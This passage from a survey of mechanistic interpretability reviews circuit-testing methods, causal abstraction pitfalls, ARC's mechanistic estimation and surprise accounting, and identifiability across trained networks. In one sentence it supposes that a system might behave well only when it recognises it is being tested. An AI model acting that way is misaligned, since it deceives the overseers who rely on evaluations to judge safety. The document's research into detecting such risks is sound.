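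Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that these results led the team to stop doing interpretability research within months. Shlegeris believes nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy models, and recommends judging work on network internals by its results on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. That fits Shlegeris's view, since the modular addition network is a toy model.

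### Practising on networks with known algorithms

To check whether a test accepts correct explanations and rejects wrong ones, researchers need networks whose algorithms they already know. *Tracr* (2023) provides a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed around the operations transformers can perform. Because the program determines the weights, researchers know what each important component does.

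Compiled networks are much tidier than ordinary trained networks, so a method that works on them might not work on trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trained 85 transformers to follow compiled programs, and one to follow a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2. During training, the researchers swapped activations between inputs and rewarded the network for giving the output that the program predicted. They also penalised any effect on the output from components outside the intended circuit. The trained networks passed all the swaps in a validation set, and their weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights do.

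In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these networks to test whether language models can explain a circuit that has already been found. A language model agent examines one component at a time, proposes what that component does, writes code to test the idea, and revises it if the test fails. The researchers ran this procedure with four language models available in early 2026.

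The best results were 79% for assigning components to one of five broad roles and 83% for describing the overall task. The best score for describing exactly what each component does was 0.59 out of 1, so an agent can often recognise a task without getting the mechanism right. The stronger models' first guesses were usually consistent with what they had observed. More of the failures came from incomplete tests, code that didn't run and hypotheses the agent never confirmed or ruled out.

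Khan and colleagues also tried the procedure on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components. This is weaker evidence than the results on the purpose-trained networks, because other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit and Claude might have seen it.

### Scores that depend on the replacement

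Researchers can also use networks with known circuits to find out when a test gives the wrong result. They often score a circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how closely the output matches the original network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits with better scores reproduce the behaviour better in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They swapped some components for others in published language-model circuits and in known circuits from *InterpBench*, making variants of the same size, and compared each circuit's score with its performance on new prompts.

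One task was to complete a range of years so that the second year is later than the first. With activations resampled from other prompts, the worse of two variants got the higher score in 4.4% of pairs. With zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the variant with the higher score did about 26 percentage points worse on average. Zeros did better than averages in another task, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. When the researchers compared the published circuit for this task with its variants, the scores were wrong in 3.9% of cases with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

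These comparisons somewhat favour resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure performance on new prompts. But even when both measurements used resampling, the worse circuit got the higher score in 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits found by four automated search methods in ordinary language models. A better search algorithm would not solve this problem, since it would still select the circuit with the highest score.

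The likely cause is that the replacements change the inputs to the components inside the circuit, which then behave differently than in the intact network. The researchers selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

### Swaps that activate unused paths

Swapping real activations can still produce a state that never occurs naturally, as in the example of network A. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case in which all the natural states lie on or inside a circle. If the radius is 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

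Suppose a later unit computes *r*(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.5), where *r* is the rectifier. Inside the circle, *h*₁ + *h*₂ is never more than 1.41, so this unit outputs 0 in normal use. After the swap, the sum is 2 and the unit outputs 0.5. If the unit pushes the output towards the predicted answer, the swap will seem to confirm the hypothesis through a path the network never uses.

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden path like the one above or changes the network's behaviour on inputs that the researchers didn't test. A shift that is harmless for a claim about the final output can still make a claim about a particular layer misleading.

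### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS restricts the translation between network and algorithm to a rotation, but the general definition of causal abstraction does not. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, practically any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task.

The proof rests on mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. Each layer must have a different state for each input and be able to lead to every possible output. The network must be large enough for its layers to hold the algorithm's variables.

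Roughly, the result holds because a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself, so the test reveals very little about the network. If a hidden state differs for every input, the map can recover the input from it and calculate any variable the algorithm needs. After the swap, the map only has to produce a hidden state that leads to the predicted output, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists.

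This also happens in practice. With a flexible map, Sutter, Minder and colleagues got more than 80% accuracy on the task with two equalities from a network with random weights. On the task of naming the recipient, they got 100% from language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task.

For an algorithm that stores the whole first item, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their flexible maps were too small. Rotations gave more sensible results on the recipient task, where their accuracy came close to 100% only for the fully trained model and broadly followed the model's own performance.

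### False features with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. One direction separates the inputs and the other changes the output, but the network does not use the first to set the second.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first, *g*, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman. The second, *n*, determines the verb, which is "are" if *n* is positive and "is" otherwise. All the sentences have a singular subject, so *n* is always −1. We can describe the same state with the coordinates *u* = *g* and *v* = *n* − *g*, so *n* = *u* + *v*.

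A sentence about a man has *u* = −1 and *v* = 0. If we replace its *u* with the 1 from a sentence about a woman, *n* becomes 1 and the verb changes to "are". The opposite swap gives *n* = −3, so the verb is "is". Although *g* has no effect on the verb, our choice of coordinates makes both swaps support the false claim that the network uses "is" for a man and "are" for a woman.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this false rule in a language model, Pythia-1b, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. For 27 + 64, a successful swap would remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. In a 2025 benchmark, rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but the more flexible map found one that passed the test.

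Further checks suggested that the model does not use this variable to add. Removing the two directions involved lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as removing random directions. The researchers could also make the same carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10. The removal test is not conclusive, because other components might compensate, but together the results make it unlikely that the researchers had found the model's own carry step.

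### Restricting the map and the claim

Researchers can respond by using simple maps and reporting how the score changes as the maps become more complicated. They can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If that network scores nearly as well, the score probably comes from the map rather than from anything the trained network learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow, because that depends on how networks store information, which is still in dispute.

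Philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to say which physical systems carry out a given computation. If any mapping is allowed, almost every system carries out almost every computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue for considering the choice of mappings together with generalisation and prediction. A mapping that works only on the examples used to find it is of little use. However, the random networks scored highly on new pairs of inputs, so researchers also need to try new kinds of input.

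Another response is to keep the swapped states realistic. Grant and colleagues trained the map with a penalty for producing states far from natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. The researchers consider this a first step. The penalty may not remove false features like the carry variable, since a swap can move the network into a state that is natural for other inputs.

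The results for the carry variable suggest two more checks. Researchers can remove the directions they have found to see whether the network depends on them. They can also compare the direction that separates the inputs with the one that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that these two directions could line up for a task the model really does, making verbs agree with their subjects in number, but were at right angles for the false features.

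Researchers can also limit what they claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of evidence and argue that a claim needs the kind that matches it. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | We can read refusal from this layer | The layer produces the refusal |
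| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the kinds of prompt tested | This is the model's mechanism for refusing, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
| For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this case | The same change will work on other prompts |

By this standard, a circuit that passes an ablation test supports a claim only about that ablation on the prompts tested. To call the circuit the mechanism behind the behaviour, researchers have to rule out the alternatives, including other algorithms that pass the same swap tests.

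## Measuring how much of the performance is explained

An explanation can pass every swap test and still account for only part of what a network does. Researchers often report how much of the performance remains when they keep only the parts they have explained. But they measure this by running the network, so the result may depend on details of those parts that the explanation leaves out.

A stricter test is to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights and the explanation, without measuring it on examples. Researchers have done this with proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy, and with estimates, which are meant to be close but come with no guarantee.

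### Proving a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. For four numbers with 64 possible values each, this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs.

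Understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible. These transformers pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore check only the hardest case for each combination of the largest number, the last number and one competing number, which gives at most 64³ (about 262,000) cases. The shorter proof usually guarantees a lower level of performance, because it treats every input with the same combination as if it were the hardest one.

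Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Length and tightness together can therefore measure understanding, since a better explanation should guarantee higher performance with a proof of the same length, or the same performance with a shorter proof. The proofs mentioned earlier, for networks that combine permutations, used this method.

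The main obstacle is the small effects that an explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points according to the explanation, but the network also contains 100 small effects that each add or subtract 0.1. In the worst case they subtract 10 in total, so without more information about them, we can't prove that the network gives the right answer. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel. Their total then has a standard deviation of 1 and outweighs the lead only about 0.1% of the time. An accuracy of 99.9% is therefore a sensible estimate, but nobody has proved that the effects are independent.

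### Estimates that reason from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, accepts estimates of this kind. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, proposes that an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, not generalised from sample runs. In practice the Center often estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss and easier to discuss.

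The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of the difference. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs tested. If each input consists of ten binary values, there are 1,024 possible inputs, so the estimated average would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1. Raising it to 1 would require a reason, based on the network's structure, why the other inputs also give 1.

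An explanation can correct an estimate of a circuit's output without any sampling. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when two conditions hold: *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Each condition holds for a quarter of random inputs, so an estimator that treats them as independent predicts an output of 1 for 1/16 of inputs. An explanation that shows both conditions depend on *x*₂ corrects this to 1/8.

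Wu (2024) tried this in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* on a transformer trained to find the largest of ten numbers. Wu followed the spread of possible values through the attention scores and outputs, and treated quantities as independent where exact calculation was too difficult. The estimate for the average probability of the right answer was 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. A guess of "nearly 1" would also have been close, so Wu added random noise to the weights to produce 100 networks of varying quality. The estimates for these networks were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

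The word "mechanistic" still has no exact definition. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) offers the rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, someone making a mechanistic estimate can't assume they are correlated in general. Much of the work on language models would break this rule, because researchers fit their formulas to recorded activations.

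### Comparing an estimate with sampling

The Center judges a mechanistic estimate partly by comparing its error with that of sampling, for the same amount of computing. If we run a network on *N* random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of a single result. For a network with an accuracy of 95.3%, *V* is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, so the typical error with 10,000 runs is about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computing should be at least as accurate.

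The Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network design, some mechanistic estimator can match sampling at every computing budget if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights.

The principle as stated so far would allow an explanation that simply contains the answer. The Center therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. A short explanation can't list the answers to every possible question, so it has to describe structure that is useful for all of them.

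The argument for the principle is that any result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure. The rest is chance, which the estimator can check directly. Suppose a network has 100 binary inputs but uses only the first ten, and by chance outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 patterns. An estimator that is given the list of relevant inputs can check all 1,024 patterns and get the exact figure, whereas a sampler needs about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%.

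The advantage can be much larger for rare failures. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the chance of all three by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

### Counting surprise

An explanation can have low error and still be incomplete. To measure completeness, the Center uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck remains unexplained. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries *k* bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

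Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 20 heads in a row, which is 20 bits of surprise. If we "explain" it by checking each answer separately, the performance is no longer surprising, but the result of each check carries one bit of surprise, so the total is still 20 bits. If instead all the answers follow from one property of the weights that had a 1 in 8 chance of arising, the total falls to 3 bits.

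The total surprise doesn't have to reach zero, because training selected the network for its performance. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks uses about 10 bits of selection, so a 1 in 1,024 result would be expected. The Center says we fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation used to select it.

### Ten weights

*AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, for testing these ideas. The Center has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. Their hidden units use the rectifier *r* and have no biases:

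*h*ₜ₊₁ = *r*(*W*_hh *h*ₜ + *W*_hi *x*ₜ)

After the last number, the network multiplies the hidden state by a table of output weights to give each position a score.

The smallest of these networks has two hidden units and reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so its task is to find the smaller one. It is easiest to start with a perfect version that the Center built by hand. Calling the hidden units *a* and *b*, the rules for reading a number *x* are:

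*a* ← *r*(*x* − *a* + *b*)
*b* ← *r*(−*x* + *a* − *b*)

After both numbers, *a* is *r*(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and *b* is *r*(*x*₀ − *x*₁), the same pair of differences that network B used earlier. The network chooses the first position if *a* is larger and the second if *b* is larger. For 3 followed by 5, the units go from (3, 0) to (2, 0), so the network correctly chooses the first position.

The trained network has the same signs but less tidy weights. The difference between its two output scores is

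Δ = *px*₀ − *qx*₁

where *p* and *q* are positive numbers that depend on which hidden units are active. A positive Δ means that the network chooses the second position. The possible inputs form a plane, which divides into six wedges with constant *p* and *q*.

In four wedges only one hidden unit is active, and the network is always right. In the other two, both units are active, and the line *x*₀ = *x*₁ runs through the middle. The network would be perfect there if *p* and *q* were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, which slightly tilts the boundary between its two answers. Since the test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, the error rate is the share of a full circle between the tilted boundary and the correct one:

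1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The Alignment Research Center counts the surprise as follows.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the hidden units, which would work for any weights | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four hidden-to-hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
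| Check whether *p* or *q* is larger in each of the four one-unit wedges | 4 |
| Check that *p* and *q* agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two remaining wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left after the explanation | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

The Center considers this a full understanding because training probably had to make *p* and *q* nearly equal, which would account for the largest item. But nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation the training used, so this conclusion is partly a judgement.

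### Thirty-two weights

The next network has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and has an accuracy of 98.5%. Checking every region separately is already a poor explanation at this size. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so with more steps the surprise in the checks would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

The Center instead used approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduced the number of calculations and the surprise. It produced two estimates, which use different amounts of computing and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. The Center describes the network as "more-or-less" fully understood. The analysis also showed how to hand-build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

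### Four hundred and thirty-two weights

The network that has defeated the Center has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its neurons are easy to understand. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 approximately follow these rules, with the previous values on the right:

*n*₂ ← *r*(*n*₂ + *n*₄)
*n*₄ ← *r*(*x* − *n*₂ − *n*₄)

Suppose *n*₂ + *n*₄ is the largest number so far, or 0 if there has been no positive number. Neuron 2 copies this maximum. Neuron 4 records how far the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. Their new sum is therefore the new maximum. Both neurons start at 0, so their sum equals the maximum at every step.

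Neurons 6 and 7 use these values:

*n*₆ ← *r*(*n*₂ − *x*)
*n*₇ ← *r*(*n*₂ + *n*₄ − *x*)

Neuron 7 gives the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest. The table shows what happens when the network reads 4, 2, 5 and 3.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Largest so far | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
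| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 2 because the maximum is 5 and the latest number is 3. Neuron 6 is 1 because the maximum without the 5 is 4. The two neurons differ only when the number left out is the largest, and in that case neuron 6 reveals the second-largest value. Neuron 1 combines all four of these neurons to leave out the number one place further back:

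*n*₁ ← *r*(*n*₂ + *n*₄ + *n*₆ − *n*₇ − *x*)

The Center extended this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maximums. It has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

The hand-built network does the task better than the trained one, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works. The hand-built network has more neurons, and the Center could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. Most of the other 11 trained neurons have many strong connections, so they don't form small circuits like the one above. The formulas are also approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. As a result, the Center could not use its partial understanding to estimate the 95.3% well. It said an estimate as efficient as sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

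Readers have since found more of the network's structure. One described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 in terms of the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network, and that the network makes no mistakes when all inputs except the two largest are zero. The network also seems to represent its answer differently depending on which of those two comes first. After a large input, the same neurons tend to stay active, so the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation.

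These findings describe the network much better than the five neurons alone do. But they are based largely on observed activations, so a mechanistic estimate still requires deriving them from the weights.

### Starting with random networks

The Center wants an algorithm to produce the estimates for large networks, rather than analysing them by hand in this way. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is an untrained network with random weights. The much harder inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights.

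For the base case, the Center calculates statistics for each layer from those of the previous layer. The average activation in the first layer can be calculated exactly. If a unit has weights 3 and 4 on two independent inputs from a standard normal distribution, its weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its average after the rectifier is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. The method tracks means, variances, covariances and some higher-order statistics called cumulants, and approximates the rest. Hilton reports that it is more accurate than sampling on wide random networks for the same amount of computing.

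The method breaks down as networks become deeper, so the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd organised a public contest to improve it. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes the task. Contestants had to write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They could use any approach, but the Center strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

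This did not happen in Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries. One team had tested how much the formulas could improve by giving them the true means and covariances at every layer. Even with these unattainable inputs, the formulas would have placed only about fifth.

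Many strong entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread as evenly as possible. Others used the weights to improve a sample. Liston, in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, compared the sampled averages at layer 22 with averages calculated mainly from the weights. The difference shows how unrepresentative the sample is. Liston's program carried this difference forward to the last layer and subtracted 60% of the result from the answer. The calculation from the weights was too inaccurate to give the final answer, but it contained useful information about the network.

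For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make the formulas more competitive. In a comparison by jamesrahenry, sampling overtook the formulas at about 24 layers in networks 64 units wide, but only beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 units wide, which suggests why the change should help. One Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined two estimates, with 75% from a calculation using the network's weights and 25% from sampling.

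### When a good score explains nothing

A method can lower the error without explaining the network, which is a weakness in judging explanations by their error. Evenly spread directions beat random sampling, but they would work equally well for someone who had no idea what the network computes. The Alignment Research Center is evidently aware of the problem, since its contest has a separate prize for algorithmic ideas. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state a preference for mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling.

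*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the Center's attempt to find a purely mathematical test that could replace its informal idea of "mechanistic". Sampling's squared error falls as *V*/*N*, so the sum of these errors over every *N* is infinite. The researchers conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this sum finite, which would make it slightly better than sampling. They could then have searched for estimators with this property without defining "mechanistic".

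They found such estimators for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a central form of the conjecture. The researchers verified the counterexample in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and now think the general conjecture is very likely false. Even if it were true, the test would be imperfect, because evenly spread samples often pass it too.

Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle. It does not refute the principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. The principle is still unproved and depends on the researchers' judgement of which methods count as mechanistic.

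### Explanations that people can't read

A more basic objection is that an accurate estimate may not help people understand how the network works. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, and expects the structure of most networks to be too complicated for anyone to understand fully. An explanation might be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read. The Center replies that nobody needs to read it, because an algorithm will use it to produce the estimate. The Center therefore wants a full explanation that an algorithm can use, while most interpretability research aims to give people a partial understanding.

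Whether this reply is satisfactory depends on the purpose. To decide whether a system is safe to use, it may be enough to know that the chance of a disastrous output is one in a billion. An estimate from the weights could be especially valuable if the system might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. A neuroscientist who wants ideas about how the brain solves a problem would learn little about that from the same number.

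The estimate partly meets the standard that Gao and Ganguli took from Feynman, since it predicts something about the network's behaviour without running every case. But they wanted scientists to be able to make such predictions themselves. In the small networks above, people noticed that a network attends to the largest number or keeps a running maximum, and this made a shorter proof or a better calculation possible. The Center expects that estimates for large networks won't depend on this kind of human understanding, because an algorithm may be able to use structure that nobody can put into words.

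## Whether the explanation is unique and holds for other networks

An explanation that passes its tests may not be the only explanation of that network that would, which is a problem of identifiability. Other networks trained in the same way from different random seeds may also do the task differently. These problems are separate, because a network could have a single clear mechanism that no other network shares, or all the networks trained on a task could work the same way and each allow many explanations.

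### Many explanations of one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for each of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, and it reports whether exactly one input is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

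- **Circuit first.** They listed every possible circuit, ran each one by itself, and kept the 85 that still did the task perfectly. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent readings.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other checks whether the first is on and the second off, or the reverse. They then looked for groups of units that could store each algorithm's intermediate results, and tested them with swaps. They found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

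One network can support two accounts of how it works. Suppose we put networks A and B from earlier side by side in a larger network that averages their outputs and answers 1 if the average is above ¼. A and B are both always right, so the average is 0 or 1 and the larger network is always right too. If we remove either half, the average is 0 or ½, and the answers are still right. A researcher who found only A's half would say that the network counts its inputs, and one who found only B's half would say that it compares them, although it does both.

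Some of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found may differ less than this. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, since one extra connection is enough to make a new circuit. A circuit that works by itself may also not be the one the full network relies on. The raw counts therefore overstate how much the explanations conflict, but the two algorithms do differ in their intermediate computations.

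Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one algorithm match, and none had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

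### Whether we need a single explanation

One response is to accept several explanations as long as they help people predict or control the network. Either account of the combined network above predicts its answers on the task. But an engineer who disabled only one half would not remove the network's ability to do the task.

If we do want a single explanation, we can't rely on simplicity to choose it. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different algorithm because it needs one more unit. They suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. This would rule out both of the one-sided accounts of the combined network. They also mention Vilas and colleagues' proposal to require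 several kinds of evidence.

It may not always be possible to reach a single explanation. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny compared with language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why.

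### What networks trained on the same task have in common

The largest comparison of recurrent networks found a lot of shared structure. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: storing three bits, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. The networks covered 96 combinations of design, size and training settings, with 30 random seeds for each.

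The researchers first checked how well a linear formula could match one network's activations to another's. The results depended heavily on the networks' design. A trained network could even be more similar to an untrained network of the same design than to a trained one of a different design. A high similarity score may therefore reflect how two networks are built more than how they do the task.

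The researchers then compared the networks' fixed points. For the three-bit task, they started each network 100 times near every fixed point and recorded where it went. This let them map the routes between fixed points, ignoring their exact positions. The maps were very similar across all the designs. However, the researchers discarded fewer than 10% of the networks because they did not have the most common number of fixed points, which made the remaining networks look more uniform than the full set.

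Other tasks produce more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorted 400 networks trained to reproduce a time interval into several types of solution. A network's activity on the training task only partly predicted its type, because the types also depended on what the network did beyond the training range. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), a group of units that produces one slow rhythm stayed largely separate from the other units in every training run, but the rest of the structure varied. Studying only one of these networks would not have shown which parts of its explanation apply to the others.

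### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Even if every seed leads to the same solution, other solutions may exist. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) searched for them in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained an ordinary network, then a second one on the same task with a penalty if a linear formula could predict the first network's activity from the second's. A third network had to differ from both. The penalty ignored the activity that directly produces the output, since all the networks had to produce the same output.

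The researchers penalised how well the second network's activity predicts the first's. This prevents the second network from keeping a copy of the old solution obscured by a lot of irrelevant activity, because the first network's activity would still be easy to predict from the copy. If they had penalised prediction in the other direction, the second network could have kept the copy, since the first network's activity would not predict the irrelevant activity.

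Qian and Pehlevan tried this on three tasks. On each task, 40 ordinary networks with different seeds and initial weights all found the standard solution, which uses fixed points as its memory. The penalised networks used oscillations instead. For example, when the task was to remember an angle, ordinary networks stored it as a position on a ring of fixed points, while a penalised network's activity kept rotating and preserved the order of the angles.

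The penalised networks usually did a little worse under normal conditions, but one of them remembered angles much better than the ordinary networks when the noise was strong and the delay was long. This suggests that its solution really was different. The agreement among ordinary networks is therefore evidence of what training tends to find, not of what the task requires. This matters to neuroscientists because the brain learns in other ways and may have reached one of the other solutions.

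### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more similar any two solutions are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. They define task A as harder than task B if every network that can do A can also do B. For example, very different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. If the principle is right, a network trained on a hard, realistic task is more likely to resemble the brain. Cao and Yamins say it is an empirical question how strongly real tasks constrain their solutions.

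By their definition, the harder task can't have more solutions than the easier one, but the remaining solutions aren't necessarily more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects that a few very different solutions are more varied than many nearly identical ones. Suppose the easier task's solutions lay on a line at the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Two of them would differ by 3.7 on average. If the harder task left only the solutions at 1 and 10, those two would differ by 9.

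In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle by training 3,400 recurrent networks on easier and harder versions of four tasks to see whether the harder versions produced more similar networks. They made the tasks harder mainly by adding inputs and outputs, such as more bits to remember. This fits Cao and Yamins's definition, because a network that can store four bits can also store three.

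They compared how the networks' activity changed over time, how similar their weights were after matching the units, and how much their errors varied on trials longer than those in training. They also studied three other changes.

| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More change to internal features in training | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
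| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The results support the principle for activity but not for weights. Huang and colleagues think this is because a harder task moves the weights further from their random starting values, so the weights vary more between networks. Whether two networks share a solution therefore depends on whether we compare their activity or their weights.

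The experiment is also limited because Huang and colleagues could compare only the solutions that training found, while the principle is about all the solutions that exist. Qian and Pehlevan suggest testing the principle more directly by checking whether alternative solutions become harder to find as the task gets harder.

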